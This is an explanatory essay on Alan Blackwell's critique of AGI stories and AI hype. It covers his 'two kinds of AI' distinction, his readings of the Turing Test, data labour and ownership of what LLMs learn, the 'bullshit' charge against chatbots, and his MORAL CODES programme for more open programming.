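# Alan Blackwell's critique of AGI stories, AI hype and existential-risk arguments

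## Who is Alan Blackwell, and what does he object to?

Alan Blackwell is a computer scientist and programming-language designer from New Zealand, and Professor of Interdisciplinary Design at the University of Cambridge. He argues that talk of artificial general intelligence draws more on fiction than on engineering, and that it hides the people whose work AI systems reuse and the companies that control the software. In his book *Moral Codes* (2024), he proposes better programming languages as a remedy, so that more people can tell computers what to do and understand what the machines are doing.

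Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that would match people across most mental tasks. Blackwell uses the term more narrowly, for the prediction that today's methods will grow into human-like minds. The difference matters because a system could in principle do most mental work as well as people do without having a human-like mind. Superintelligence is AI that would far exceed people in nearly all mental tasks. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Some researchers think superintelligence would pose such a risk because people might lose control of systems more capable than themselves.

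In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed an imitation game, now called the Turing Test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in written conversation. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind ChatGPT and its rivals, have made that game look much easier. Engineers train an LLM on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, and usually train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Blackwell (2024), in *Re:Generating the Tools of Knowledge*, accepts that recent systems have "largely met the challenge" Turing posed, but he objects to what others conclude from this.

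### From control engineering to Cambridge

Blackwell trained as a control engineer, learning to design machinery that measures some quantity and corrects itself, as a thermostat does. According to VLHCC's *Moral Codes* (2024), a note for the book's launch at a conference on visual programming languages, he built his first such language in 1983. Visual languages replace some or all of a program's text with diagrams, and his let engineers specify the control of a cement batching plant in Wellington, his home town. He has been working on how people can best instruct machines ever since.

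He came to AI soon afterwards. The University of Cambridge's profile, *Alan Blackwell*, lists engineering at Auckland, comparative religion at Massey and AI at Victoria University of Wellington, followed by psychology at Cambridge. Blackwell (2025) recalls in *Two cultures of interdisciplinarity* that AI attracted him as a field where engineering and philosophy might coexist. His supervisor, Peter Andreae, had just come home from twelve years at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's (MIT) AI laboratory with a suitcase of technical memos that the American defence research agency had funded. Blackwell saw AI as an American project with American ideals, and he still describes it that way.

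In the 1980s he learned mostly symbolic AI, in which engineers wrote down rules and categories and the program reasoned from them. He then moved to Britain and worked as an "AI engineer", first at the consultancy Cambridge Consultants and later at Hitachi. According to the conference note, one of his designs, a system that applies expert rules to emergencies on the London Underground, was still running on the Central and Jubilee lines in 2024. He says he left industry for a doctorate in psychology because the main obstacle to his AI products was how little the engineers understood their users, which better algorithms would not have fixed.

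This history explains much of his impatience with hype. Blackwell has watched techniques go out of fashion and return under new names. An earlier generation's cybernetics became "adaptive closed loop control" when he was a young engineer, and AI researchers now call it reinforcement learning. He also stresses how far a laboratory demonstration is from a product that people can rely on. After forty years, he writes, he is "relatively unimpressed" when one camp or another says the grail is about to turn up. That is a reasonable starting point, but it cannot settle whether a particular new system works. Someone who had discounted every announcement since 1985 would have been right for a long time and then badly wrong about fluent conversation, as Blackwell concedes in his remark about Turing.

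### Critical technical practice

Blackwell calls his work "critical technical practice", a phrase he takes from Philip Agre, who was a student at MIT's AI laboratory in the 1980s. Agre proposed that engineers examine the assumptions of their field while continuing to build systems in it.

Agre's worry started with the names that programmers give to pieces of code. A researcher may label a routine "reason" or "learn". The label helps people who read the code, but the compiled program would run identically if the routine were called "step 12". Agre complained that AI researchers used such labels in their publications to support philosophical claims that the code did not justify. He wanted engineers to learn the philosophy whose vocabulary they were borrowing. He also thought that philosophers could contribute little to AI unless they helped to build it. Blackwell compares them to a professor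 of surgery, who ought to operate and not just comment on other people's operations.

*Objective Functions, Deep Learning and Random Forests* (2017) is a good example of Blackwell's own use of the method. An objective function is the numerical score that engineers train a machine-learning system to improve. "Objective" here means only a goal, but in a discussion of knowledge it seems to mean "impartial". Blackwell argues that confusion arises when computer scientists with little training in the theory of knowledge talk to philosophers with little training in engineering, and neither side notices that the word has changed its meaning. He does not accuse mathematicians of misunderstanding their own term, which any expert would explain if pressed.

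He also experiments with language models. Blackwell's annotated list, *Publications*, records a 2021 conference panel where he and three colleagues presented papers written with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model they had trained further on their own academic prose. In 2025 he and three co-authors used ChatGPT to make a detector for "sloppy" language. In 2024 he had Anthropic's Claude rewrite one of his blog posts in a more scholarly style for a policy newsletter. A human copy editor then made over a hundred changes and, Blackwell reckoned, spent more time on the article than its credited author had. He also answered a publisher's invitation with an LLM-written proposal for a special issue, which he said was by a friend. The publisher replied enthusiastically and asked to meet the friend, but stopped sending invitations after Blackwell explained what he had done.

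These anecdotes concern only one article and one publisher, and he tells them partly for comedy. But they show that he uses the tools he criticises and finds them good enough for routine prose.

But Agre's prescription has become harder to follow. As Blackwell himself points out, the advances behind LLMs came first from corporate laboratories, using money, computing power and data that those companies had already amassed. An academic can retrain a small model or design a new way of working with a large one, but that is far from building the systems that most arguments about AGI concern. Blackwell is an insider to AI as a field, but his published work gives him much less of an inside view of the companies that train the strongest models, so he has less authority on what those models can do than on how people use software.

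In his 2025 essay, Blackwell divides academic life into makers and critics, a division he thinks runs deeper than the one between sciences and humanities. Asked where he stands, he answers "Uncomfortably". He questions whether one person can really be both in a field as young as AI, though he writes that many aspire to it, "perhaps including myself".

### Two kinds of AI

*Moral Codes* draws on a distinction Blackwell made in an earlier journal essay, *The two kinds of artificial intelligence* (2023). The first kind of AI is engineering that produces machines to do useful work. People can judge these machines by measurement, for example by checking whether a plant delivers the right weight of cement. The second kind is an attempt at self-knowledge, the study of human beings as subjects. Blackwell thinks AI research has confused these two aims. He adds that many journalists, investors and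 philosophers who comment on AI have spent too little time finding out what its engineers make.

The terms "object" and "subject" in the essay's full title are easy to misread. In Blackwell's essay the subject is us, whereas the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* separates AI systems as objects from AI systems as subjects. Its second heading covers ethics for the machines themselves, including whether a machine could be a moral agent.

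The book bases the contrast on what software represents. McCarty (2023), announcing *Moral Codes* to a digital-humanities mailing list, summarised it as saying that programming languages are representations specialists use to solve engineering problems, while AI has aimed to create representations of humans, in the line of Pygmalion and Frankenstein. Blackwell therefore classes this kind of AI as literature. The essay sorts AI by what researchers are studying and the book by what they are trying to make. These divisions differ slightly, but in both works he attacks the imitation of people as a goal for computing and the habit of treating an engineering success as a step towards an artificial person.

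Blackwell does not object to automation itself. He spent his first career on it, and McCarty's summary of the book includes the promise of "labour-saving opportunities" from new programming languages. In the 2024 draft, Blackwell says he prefers understanding the new text tools to a "neo-Luddite rejection" of them.

Distinguishing the two kinds also has a practical use. Blackwell asked several academic publishers for a technical definition of the "AI" that their authorship rules were meant to regulate. Some referred him to official definitions, which can be broad enough to cover the thermostat on his boiler. Others described future systems that seemed to come from marketing or science fiction. He argues that attempts to enforce the rules will fail if nobody can tell routine, dangerous and imaginary functions apart.

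LLMs are hard to place in this scheme because a single system now seems to belong on both sides. It learns from human writing and answers like a person, but people also use it for practical work such as programming. Blackwell responded in 2025 by describing LLMs as "purely imitative" at a technical level. He thinks it is dangerous that their text looks as if it came from explicit descriptions and rules that an engineer could inspect. The warning is sensible, but "purely" overstates the case. Training starts with predicting human text, but developers now also reward models for solving mathematical and programming problems whose answers a computer can check, whether or not the solutions resemble anything a person would write.

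The publicity for his book is misleading in the opposite direction. New Books Network's *Alan F. Blackwell, "Moral Codes"* says AI researchers have built technology that is "creative, self-aware, and emotional", which is nearly the reverse of Blackwell's position on LLMs.

### The main texts

Blackwell developed the critique over about eight years, mostly in short pieces for readers outside computer science. The date of each piece affects how far it applies to present systems. The 2017 paper came five years before ChatGPT, and its examples are stock prices and photographs of fish. *Moral Codes* is dated 2024, but the full text was already online in September 2023.

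- May 2017: *Objective Functions, Deep Learning and Random Forests*, a paper for a Cambridge workshop of anthropologists, philosophers and historians of science. It explains machine learning to them and asks whose judgments the systems replay. A version appeared in 2019 in HAU, a journal of ethnographic theory, as *Objective functions: (In)humanity and inequity in artificial intelligence*.
- 2021: "Ethnographic artificial intelligence", the plan for a year of fieldwork, mainly in sub-Saharan Africa, which the Covid-19 pandemic interrupted. Blackwell's home page, *Alan Blackwell*, puts the underlying question simply: what would AI look like if Africans had invented it?
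- 2023: *The two kinds of artificial intelligence*, in the journal Interdisciplinary Science Reviews.
- 9 November 2023: *Oops! We Automated Bullshit*, a blog post in response to the AI summit that the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had just convened. Blackwell borrows the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of a bullshitter, someone who pays no attention to whether a statement is true, and applies it to the output of LLMs. He suggests that Britain would gain more from regulating bullshit than from regulating AI.
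- June 2024: *Re:Generating the Tools of Knowledge*, a workshop draft about LLMs and academic publishing. Its second half concerns a drone metal band in which he plays the double bass.
- August 2024: *Moral Codes: Designing Alternatives to AI*, from MIT Press, the longest statement of his views and the one that proposes an alternative.
- October 2025: *Two cultures of interdisciplinarity*, the reflective essay on makers and critics. In the same year he and colleagues in the Pacific published "Making relations", on Māori and Pasifika perspectives on AI. The newest entries on Blackwell's own list date from 2025.

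## Why does he call AGI literature and not engineering?

Blackwell makes this argument across the 2017 paper, *Moral Codes* and two later essays. People have always made images of themselves, and he sees AI that imitates people as another such image. He thinks believers in AGI mistake the image for a forecast, reading Turing's imitation game as a prediction that machines will come to have minds. They expect more computing power to bring this about, but he sees no technical reason why it should. He argues that when a machine seems to think, other people have already done the thinking and the user has filled in the rest.

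### Statues, monsters and robots

McCarty's announcement of *Moral Codes* places AI in a tradition that includes the Greek myth of Pygmalion, the sculptor whose statue came to life; *Frankenstein*; and *Rossum's Universal Robots*, the 1920 Czech play that gave English the word "robot". Blackwell extended the idea to LLMs in 2025, when he grouped them with paintings and sculptures as portrayals of humanity.

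Some history supports Blackwell's view. University of Cambridge's *Prof. Sarah Dillon* describes a literary scholar's research into what Turing was reading, including Samuel Butler's and George Bernard Shaw's imaginings of intelligent machines. AI researchers also influenced fiction. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, advised on the screenplay of *2001: A Space Odyssey*, whose computer HAL could pass Turing's test "with ease". More recently, Elon Musk told Rishi Sunak that AI was a "magic genie" that would end the need for work, a remark Blackwell quotes while pointing out that the word "magic" has the letters AGI in the middle.

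But the same tradition, as McCarty lists it, includes the clockwork figures of Jacques de Vaucanson and the Jaquet-Droz family, which were real machines. One of the Jaquet-Droz figures is a mechanical boy that dips a quill in ink and writes a short text set by the operator. It represents a person and is also a fine piece of engineering. Literary ancestry therefore cannot show that a machine will fail. Several pioneers of rocketry took up the subject after reading Jules Verne or H. G. Wells, and engineers went on to build working rockets. The ancestry may explain why people expect AI to arrive as a single character with a voice and wishes of its own, when an engineer could have chosen many other forms.

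### What Turing predicted

*Moral Codes* describes AGI as a reading of the Turing Test that turns the test into an engineering prediction. *Passed the Turing Test* (Gonçalves, 2024) supports half of this criticism. Turing kept changing his game, making the machine's rival sometimes a woman, sometimes a man and sometimes another machine. Gonçalves concludes that Turing was using a thought experiment against critics who felt sure that human beings would always be superior, rather than specifying a controlled experiment.

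Yet Turing did predict that by the end of the twentieth century a machine would play the game well and educated people would commonly speak of machines thinking. He had in mind a computer with about a billion units of storage, while the Manchester machine he worked on had roughly a thousand.

Turing's paper does contain a forecast, but the people who find one there have added the idea that the machine would have an inner life. Turing predicted how well a machine would play the imitation game and how people would talk about machines thinking, and both predictions could come true of a machine that felt nothing. He also doubted that hardware would be enough. He wrote that we might have the capacity and still not find the right program, which is close to what Blackwell says about computing power.

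Blackwell also complains, in McCarty's summary, that the easiest way to pass the test is to make people more stupid rather than to make computers more intelligent. The test depends on whether a judge can tell the machine from a person, so if people get used to conversing in stock phrases, a mediocre machine will pass. Turing wanted a judge who was not an expert on machines. As Gonçalves notes, Turing wrote in 1948 that whether we regard something as intelligent depends on our own state of mind and training as well as on the thing itself. In the 1960s the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum gathered evidence for this with a simple scripted program that held typed conversations.

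This is a good objection to the test, but it does not show that today's systems passed by that route. Blackwell himself stated in 2024 that recent advances have "largely met" Turing's challenge, which attributes this to the machines' progress. His wording is careful, though. The challenge he describes is that mechanised intellectual work can be hard to distinguish from online social interaction. A machine could manage that without a mind, and social media may not be a very demanding comparison.

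His worry about imitation as a goal has held up well. *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), from Cambridge's Centre for Human-Inspired Artificial Intelligence (CHIA), presents a *Science* article that makes a similar point. Researchers largely abandoned the test as a formal benchmark years ago, but its focus on human likeness still influences how people talk about AGI and superintelligence.

### The aeroplane and the egg

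According to *Moral Codes*, believers in AGI expect today's learning algorithms to acquire emotion, social skills and consciousness as they become more powerful. Blackwell finds this hard to justify on technical grounds. He says others have compared it to arguing that if we make aeroplanes fly fast enough, one of them will eventually lay an egg. Birds both fly and lay eggs, but copying their flight brings an engineer no closer to making something that lays eggs. Similarly, although people both talk and feel, a machine that talks may be no closer to feeling.

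The aeroplane comparison is fair as a criticism of forecasts of consciousness. There is no accepted theory of how much computation, or what kind, would produce experience, so growing computing power alone cannot support such a forecast. But the comparison is slightly too strong, because we know why an aeroplane cannot lay an egg but not what a computer would need in order to feel, or whether some future system might have it.

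The comparison doesn't work against AGI in its usual sense, because nobody needs the egg to cross the Atlantic. In February 2026 four researchers at the University of California San Diego, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, argued in *Nature* that AI systems already have general intelligence by reasonable standards. According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a report on their article with replies from philosophers, they started from a common informal definition of AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can do. They judge machines the way we judge other people's intelligence, from their conversation and their solutions to problems, without looking inside their heads. They also do not require autonomy, so an oracle that answered accurately, but only when asked, would count as intelligent.

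None of this requires a claim about consciousness, and it makes AGI something that people can test. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a paper mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, proposes a framework for these tests and says the lack of a clear one has encouraged subjective claims about AGI. That supports Blackwell's view of past claims, but the paper's remedy is measurement, which is how he thinks people should judge engineering.

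In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Marcus replies to the *Nature* article that such announcements depend on redefining AGI, and that success on individual tasks is not general intelligence. In the discussion at Daily Nous, Daniel Story noticed that the four researchers define AGI by what humans can do, but then call it an anthropocentric bias to ask for a body. Tech Policy Press' *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* comes closest to Blackwell. It treats intelligence as an inner state and asks for clear descriptions of what machines do instead of faith in humanlike thinking machines. These objections are reasons to doubt that AGI has arrived, or to prefer another word for what has arrived, but they don't make the capability definition fictional, since a system can either meet it or not.

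The egg comparison also obscures how much extra computing power has changed what these systems can do. Gonçalves notes that the abilities of language models grow with the size of the model and its training data. Some abilities, such as adding large numbers, seem to appear suddenly, partly because of how they are scored. A sum is marked right or wrong, so a model that is getting steadily closer scores zero until it gets every digit right. But the models can learn to add without anyone teaching them addition directly. The prediction that "more power will bring something new" has therefore been fairly accurate for abilities.

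The new abilities will not necessarily match the human set. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) argues that even the most capable systems will sometimes fail at seemingly obvious tasks, and that an excellent IQ test score does not justify assumptions about other abilities. The aeroplane in the joke illustrates this unevenness, since it flies faster than any bird but cannot land on a branch.

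### "Why does Juliet die?"

In a 2017 paper, Blackwell illustrates how a machine can seem to think by presenting two exchanges between a person and "an advanced artificial intelligence". In one, the person asks why Juliet dies, and the computer replies that she sees Romeo dead beside her and realises from the empty vial that he has drunk poison. In the other, the person asks what Donald Trump will do next, and the computer gives a sensible sentence about an unpredictable president.

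He then reveals that he had typed both questions into Google and that the replies were human-written text from the search results page. He guesses that a school study guide's author wrote the first and a journalist or political commentator wrote the second.

Blackwell had also tidied up the transcript. It left out that he knew where to type, ignored the Google logo and skipped an irrelevant advertisement. An observer from 1970 would have found the real screen much less convincing. Blackwell takes his explanation from Harry Collins and Martin Kusch, who wrote about what humans and machines can do. In their account, users constantly "repair" a machine's inadequate behaviour, then "attribute" the result to the machine's intelligence and discount their own.

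Blackwell could have pointed to another repair. The sentence about the vial explains how Romeo died but stops before Juliet picks up the dagger, so anyone who accepts it as an answer to the question has supplied the ending that Google left out.

Blackwell applies the same reasoning to machines that generate text. When he typed "It is a tr", Google suggested the opening words of *Pride and Prejudice* without mentioning Jane Austen. He concludes that a computer producing text or music by deep learning, the method behind LLMs, shows no more intelligence than a television shows musical understanding when it broadcasts Beethoven from the Albert Hall. The orchestra is elsewhere, and the machine is "only a medium, not an interpreter".

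This is convincing as an account of a search engine in 2017. Turing had a similar worry. Gonçalves quotes him as saying that it would be a gross form of cheating to arrange a machine's experiences so that they produced a result its makers had already planned, which he thought almost as bad as putting a man inside the machine. In Google's case, the person who wrote the study guide is in effect the man inside the machine.

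An LLM works differently. A machine that only looked up stored replies would need one for every turn a conversation could take, and the number of possible conversations grows exponentially with their length. Gonçalves cites an estimate by the computer scientist Stuart Shieber that such a machine could converse for less than a minute, even with the largest memory the known universe could hold. LLMs converse for hours, so although they have certainly memorised some passages, they cannot be fetching a finished reply each time, as Google did for Juliet.

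The philosopher Tim Maudlin, commenting at Daily Nous, thinks the size of the table doesn't matter. An imaginary look-up table could give every right answer and nobody would call it intelligent, so good answers alone cannot prove intelligence. He thinks LLMs show only that an unintelligent system with generally good output can be much smaller than the universe. He may be right that we need to know how a system produces its answers before we call it intelligent. But this does not make Blackwell's television analogy work, because a television needs an orchestra for everything it plays.

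### Answers nobody had written

Blackwell's broadest claim in 2017 was that machines seem intelligent only because they show us "human behaviour reflected back". The board games he discusses in the same paper fit this claim awkwardly. He calls backgammon, chess and Go "trivial" because each has a clearly defined objective function, the score that training tries to improve. The rules determine who has won, so nobody has to label each move as good or bad.

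Five months after Blackwell presented the paper, DeepMind unveiled AlphaGo Zero. People had supplied the rules of Go and the learning method, but no human games to learn from. The program started from random moves, learned by playing against itself, and then won all 100 games against the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. Blackwell's claim that the answers used in training can "usually" be traced to people's judgments allows for exceptions, but he did not qualify his conclusion about reflection in the same way.

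Language models start from human text, but their later training on checkable answers also rewards getting the right result, not resembling a person.

Open problems in mathematics are a harder test of the claim, because they have no known solution for a machine to repeat. Marcus rejects the announcements of AGI but grants that language models have solved some of these problems.

Blackwell's comparison with a television does not fit such solutions, because there is no earlier performance to broadcast. Repair is a poor explanation of them too. A generous reader may complete a vague sentence about Juliet, but someone checking a proof looks for missing steps. Collins and Kusch's warning matters more where people judge the output only by reading it, as with an essay or personal advice, because a reader can still supply much of the sense and credit the machine with it.

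### A reply on Blackwell's behalf

Judging by what he has written elsewhere, Blackwell might reply that a model which solves an open problem is still working with human material, because mathematicians posed the problem, defined its terms and decided what counts as a proof. In the 2024 draft, he calls machine-learning systems "immense extrapolators" trained on traces of our own actions, and a new proof could be an extrapolation from those traces.

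But the same draft also reports a view from information theory that human brains, too, can only output some transformation of their input. By that standard, every mathematician only reflects earlier ones, and "reflected back" would no longer distinguish a machine from a person.

Blackwell would do better to start from what he said about board games. As in Go, the goal of a formal proof is clear, and a computer can check whether the machine has reached it. He could welcome a machine's proof as excellent engineering and still deny that it brings machines any closer to subjective thought. This would fit his lack of excitement about "reasoning" models in 2025 and leave his objection to forecasts of machine consciousness intact.

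But Blackwell would have to give up the claim that machines only reflect human behaviour, and use the television comparison only for cases like the Google search. He would also need to say in advance which tasks count as mechanical, because if a task becomes mechanical as soon as a machine can do it, no achievement could count against him. In 2017 he observed that the exchange about Juliet would have seemed magical fifty years earlier and now induces a yawn.

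## What does he think these stories hide?

Blackwell's comparison of AI with a television implies that AI's output comes from people elsewhere, and in much of his work he tries to identify them. In his 2017 paper, he wrote that stories about general AI dehumanise the people whose work goes into it, and "empower and enrich the corporations whose wealth is derived from that work". He also thought the stories let software makers escape blame for their software. *Moral Codes* adds the complaint that most people have little say over the software they use.

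### Whose judgments does the machine learn?

The 2017 paper is mainly about supervised learning, in which engineers train a system on past cases with known answers, called the ground truth. The system guesses an answer for each case, and the objective function scores how closely the guesses match the ground truth. The training program then adjusts the system's internal numbers to raise the score, and repeats the process until the score stops improving. Blackwell compares this to a walker who pretends to be lost in the New Zealand bush while checking a hidden map at every ridge.

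Blackwell writes that often "thousands of people are paid pennies" to label training examples through services such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Amazon named the service after an eighteenth-century chess-playing "machine" with a man hidden inside. Blackwell sees no mystery when a system trained this way performs like a human, because humans supplied the performance.

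"Accuracy" in this kind of training therefore means agreement with the labels. If workers mislabel 100 of 1,000 photographs, a system that identifies every photograph correctly will score only 90%, while one that matches all the workers' labels, including the mistakes, will score 100%.

Blackwell once met a researcher who was training a system to tell men from women in photographs, using labels from crowd workers. The researcher hoped it might become an independent and objective guide to gender. Blackwell asked how it would classify a photograph of a transgender person, and the researcher said that it would report the person's "real" gender. But the system was trained only on crowd workers' guesses from pictures. Blackwell calls the AI industry a "subjectivity factory" because it replays judgments like these through machines and then claims that the results are "objective", a word whose meaning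 has shifted from "goal" to "impartial".

The slide does more harm when the question is whether someone is a criminal. Blackwell imagines a system trained on data about convicted criminals and everyone else, including their shoe size and nose length. If the ground truth includes arrest records, and police arrest people with dark skin more often, the system can improve its score by associating dark skin with crime. Anyone who takes its output as impartial will conclude that the police should arrest more people with dark skin, and those arrests could then supply the next round of ground truth.

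The example is hypothetical. Blackwell noted that police uses of AI seldom appeared in the research literature, so he could not tell how much caution anyone was applying. But skewed arrest records bias a system's calculations even when its engineers mean no harm. His argument is weaker when he traces "regression", the statistical method behind many such systems, to Francis Galton's work on heredity and eugenics. That history is real, but it doesn't bias the calculations.

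LLMs get their ground truth differently. In the first stage of training, the right answer is the next word of an existing text, so nobody has to label anything. The people who wrote the text have already done that work, usually without knowing it. Workers later compare and grade the model's replies. In the introduction to NORRAG's *AI and Digital Inequities*, a 2024 collection on education, the editor Moira Faul reports exploitative conditions for data workers in both rich and poor countries. Not all of this work is paid in "pennies" any more, because developers also hire doctors and programmers to write and grade examples.

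These stories can also hide skilled workers. In the 2024 draft, Blackwell describes companies that sell copy-editing to academics who must publish in English but are more fluent in another language. These companies train AI models on their freelance editors' work and are replacing the editors with those models. Meanwhile, the journals that recommend such services require authors to declare their own use of AI.

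### Who owns what an LLM has learned?

Blackwell says companies built LLMs from materials that include social media posts, research papers and Wikipedia. People put much of this online for anyone to use, and he calls some of its commercial reuse "enclosure", the old word for fencing off common land. He objects that companies now promote the LLM as if it were "itself the author of the knowledge that has been appropriated". In 2017 he was less critical of Google's search engine, because Google claims only to index other people's pages, whereas an employee who claimed to have written them would be a plagiarist.

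In April 2025 he turned the complaint into satire on the blog of Cambridge's Department of Computer Science and Technology, in a post titled *AI is a Business Model, not a Technology*. He imagines that a client in the early 1990s, when he worked as an AI engineer, had asked for a system to maximise financial inequality. The engineers could have exploited the early internet's ideals of sharing to harvest other people's work for free. They could then have put it into a neural network, so that nobody could trace the original owners, moved the network to private data centres and sold the results back to the people who had supplied the material. Real engineers at the time made little use of neural networks, he recalls, because they couldn't inspect or debug the contents, but in the imaginary business plan this defect is an advantage because it hides whose work was taken.

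The satire is not evidence of what any company intended. But one can check the claim in Blackwell's title. If the business model is to blame, a different kind of owner should be able to build a different kind of AI. Schneier on Security's *Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems* (2026) gives an example from Switzerland, where public institutions developed a model called Apertus. They trained it entirely on data licensed for use with AI, on public computers running on hydropower. So the technology does not require developers to take text without permission or run models for private profit. Licensing doesn't solve the problem of credit, however, because a neural network blends licensed text as thoroughly as any other. Writers who gave permission still may not be able to tell when a model has drawn on their work.

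Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, see the reuse of other people's knowledge more favourably. They argue that large models let people use information that others have accumulated, as older inventions such as pictures and writing do. Blackwell could accept nearly all of this and still object that the models, unlike a library, don't show whose work is being used.

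### "Nobody did it"

People who treat software as an author can also blame it for wrongdoing. Blackwell warned in 2017 that personifying systems such as Siri, Alexa and AlphaGo risks "indemnifying those actually responsible for their design and operation". Because a program cannot stand trial, blaming it for a crime allows what he calls "the ludicrous defense that nobody did it".

Blackwell returned to the point in May 2025, after Elon Musk's chatbot Grok had begun promoting a conspiracy theory about "white genocide" in South Africa. He titled his post on the blog of Cambridge's Department of Computer Science and Technology *Why did Elon Musk make a racist AI?*, attributing the chatbot's racism to its owner. Musk's company blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions, but a person would have made that change too.

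It can also be unclear who is to blame when a chatbot makes things up. Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* describes a lawyer who used ChatGPT for a legal brief in 2023 and cited cases that did not exist. Blame was easy to assign in that case because a named person had submitted the citations to a court.

California has since banned a legal defence very like the ludicrous one Blackwell describes. AB 316, a 2025 state law, stops defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The blogger Vivian Voss thinks this has settled the question of accountability, but defendants can still dispute what caused the harm or whether they could have foreseen it. A court may also have to divide the blame among the company that trained a model, another that built a product on it and the customer who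 used the product. Blackwell's warning is a good reason not to blame the machine, but it doesn't help much with dividing the blame among people.

### Regulating bullshit instead of AI

*Oops! We Automated Bullshit* responds to Rishi Sunak's November 2023 interview with Elon Musk. Blackwell writes that Musk's AI "magic genie" might indeed end the need for work "if producing bullshit is the only kind of work we need".

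Blackwell used "bullshit" in two senses, one of which is Frankfurt's sense of indifference to the truth. Frankfurt thought bullshit a greater enemy of the truth than lying, because a liar has to keep track of the truth to lead people away from it. Blackwell applied this sense to ChatGPT because its makers had trained it on "huge archives of bullshit" from social media as well as plenty of facts, and it had no algorithm to check which parts were true.

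The other sense comes from the anthropologist David Graeber, who wrote about "bullshit jobs". According to *Oops! We Automated Bullshit*, Graeber found that over 30% of British workers believe their job contributes nothing of value to society. They write pointless reports, pass messages between people or listen to complaints they can do nothing about. Blackwell thought ChatGPT could easily do all of this. He suggested that the next prime minister hold a summit on bullshit, to work out which jobs are worthwhile and which the country could happily lose.

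His proposal is therefore as much about work as about software. Graeber's figure is weak support for it, because a worker's low opinion of a job does not show that a machine could do it. For example, someone who listens to complaints all day may be unable to fix anything, but callers may still want a person to hear them.

The figure also changed when Blackwell had Claude rewrite the post for NORRAG. In the new version, Graeber argues that over 30% of jobs require employees to produce reports nobody reads and do other tasks a machine could easily take over. This presents workers' beliefs about their jobs as a fact about the jobs. Claude or the human copy editor may have introduced the change, and Blackwell may have left it in on purpose, since his note calls the article a "demonstration" of the principles in his post. A fluent and plausible sentence still reached a policy publication with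 its meaning altered, which is the danger he was describing.

He prefers to target bullshit partly because he doubts that anyone can define AI well enough to regulate it. The official definitions he was offered were either broad enough to cover a thermostat or borrowed from marketing and science fiction. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues similarly that the term does not refer to any coherent set of present or near-future technologies. Blackwell expects broad rules to end up like the cookie notices on websites, with every newspaper and company report carrying an almost meaningless warning that AI helped to write it. His laptop's predictive text supplied around half the words in one of his sentences when he wrote about this in 2024.

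Lawmakers can avoid some of this trouble by regulating how software is used. A rule about software that screens job applicants can apply whether or not anybody calls the software AI. "Bullshit" would be a worse term than "AI" to put in a statute, because a court would have to decide whether someone cared about the truth.

### Does the bullshit charge still hold?

The philosophers Michael Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater made a similar charge in an academic paper. Their abstract, quoted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024), distinguishes two ways a model might be a bullshitter and argues that these models clearly meet at least one definition. Springer Nature Communities' *Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?* objects that Frankfurt's concept does not fit a system that isn't an agent.

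This objection is awkward for Blackwell, who tells people not to personify software but describes it with a word for a human vice. Language Log suggests a possible answer with the phrase "bullshit by proxy". The people who sell or publish the text without checking it could be the ones who are indifferent to truth. That version suits Blackwell better because it keeps people responsible.

How often the text is wrong is a separate question, and on that his 2023 post is out of date. Chatbots now routinely search the web and can run a program to check a calculation. Where developers train them on answers that can be checked, such as whether a program runs, the objective function does reward being right. Sloan, in *all that is solid*, thinks programming suits language models so well because it combines "answers you can check" with "answers you care about". Models have also solved open problems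 in mathematics, which is hard to explain if they are indifferent to truth.

The charge holds up better for questions that nobody checks. The University of Kent's *Learning from AI's Bullshit* reports that newer models are better at many tasks but also more likely to answer questions they get wrong. In 2025, OpenAI researchers proposed an explanation that fits well with Blackwell's account of objective functions. Most tests of language models give a mark for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model can only guess at 100 questions and gets one in five right, it earns 20 marks and makes 80 false statements, whereas answering "I don't know" every time earns nothing. If each wrong answer lost a mark, guessing would score minus 60, and answering "I don't know" would score higher.

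A model's apparent indifference to truth depends partly on how engineers choose to score it, which they can change. This diagnosis is more useful than "bullshit". In *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, Routledge likewise asks critics to name specific faults instead of making a blanket moral judgment. An invented citation and an out-of-date answer have different causes, and a regulator could ask companies to fix each one.

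### MORAL CODES and the machines that write code

Blackwell's remedy is to give people more control over software. MORAL CODES stands for More Open Representations, Access to Learning, and Control Over Digital Expression. In McCarty's summary, people must be able to give computers instructions, understand what the machines are doing and make changes on their own terms.

One of the book's chapters draws lessons from Smalltalk, a programming language and computing environment that Alan Kay and his colleagues developed at Xerox in the 1970s. The windows and menus on a Smalltalk screen were themselves Smalltalk programs. A user who disliked a menu could open its code, alter a line and see the menu change without restarting the system. The representation was open, so users could learn from the code by reading it and take control by editing it. McCarty's announcement of the book traces the iPhone's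 screen and Wikipedia to this human-centred style of programming. Wikipedia has stayed closer to that style, because any reader can edit most articles, whereas an iPhone's owner cannot open a menu's code to find out how it works.

Downes, who writes about education and technology, quotes a review of *Moral Codes* in which the literary scholar Christopher Newfield calls for "widespread social means to learn everyday programming". Newfield doubts that programming skills will spread in the United States, because most American adults do not finish a single book in a year. But he thinks people should try anyway, because it is now "pretty much do or die".

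AI agents that write code from plain instructions seem to offer a way round this obstacle. A contributor to Boston Review (2024) had ChatGPT code a personal app in less than an afternoon, and agents have since become far more capable. If the aim is to let people tell computers what to do, agents have done this for more people than any programming language has. The chapter of *Moral Codes* on AI that writes code is titled "Would You Like Me to Do the Rest?" The question matters for Blackwell's programme because a person who always answers yes may never learn how the software works.

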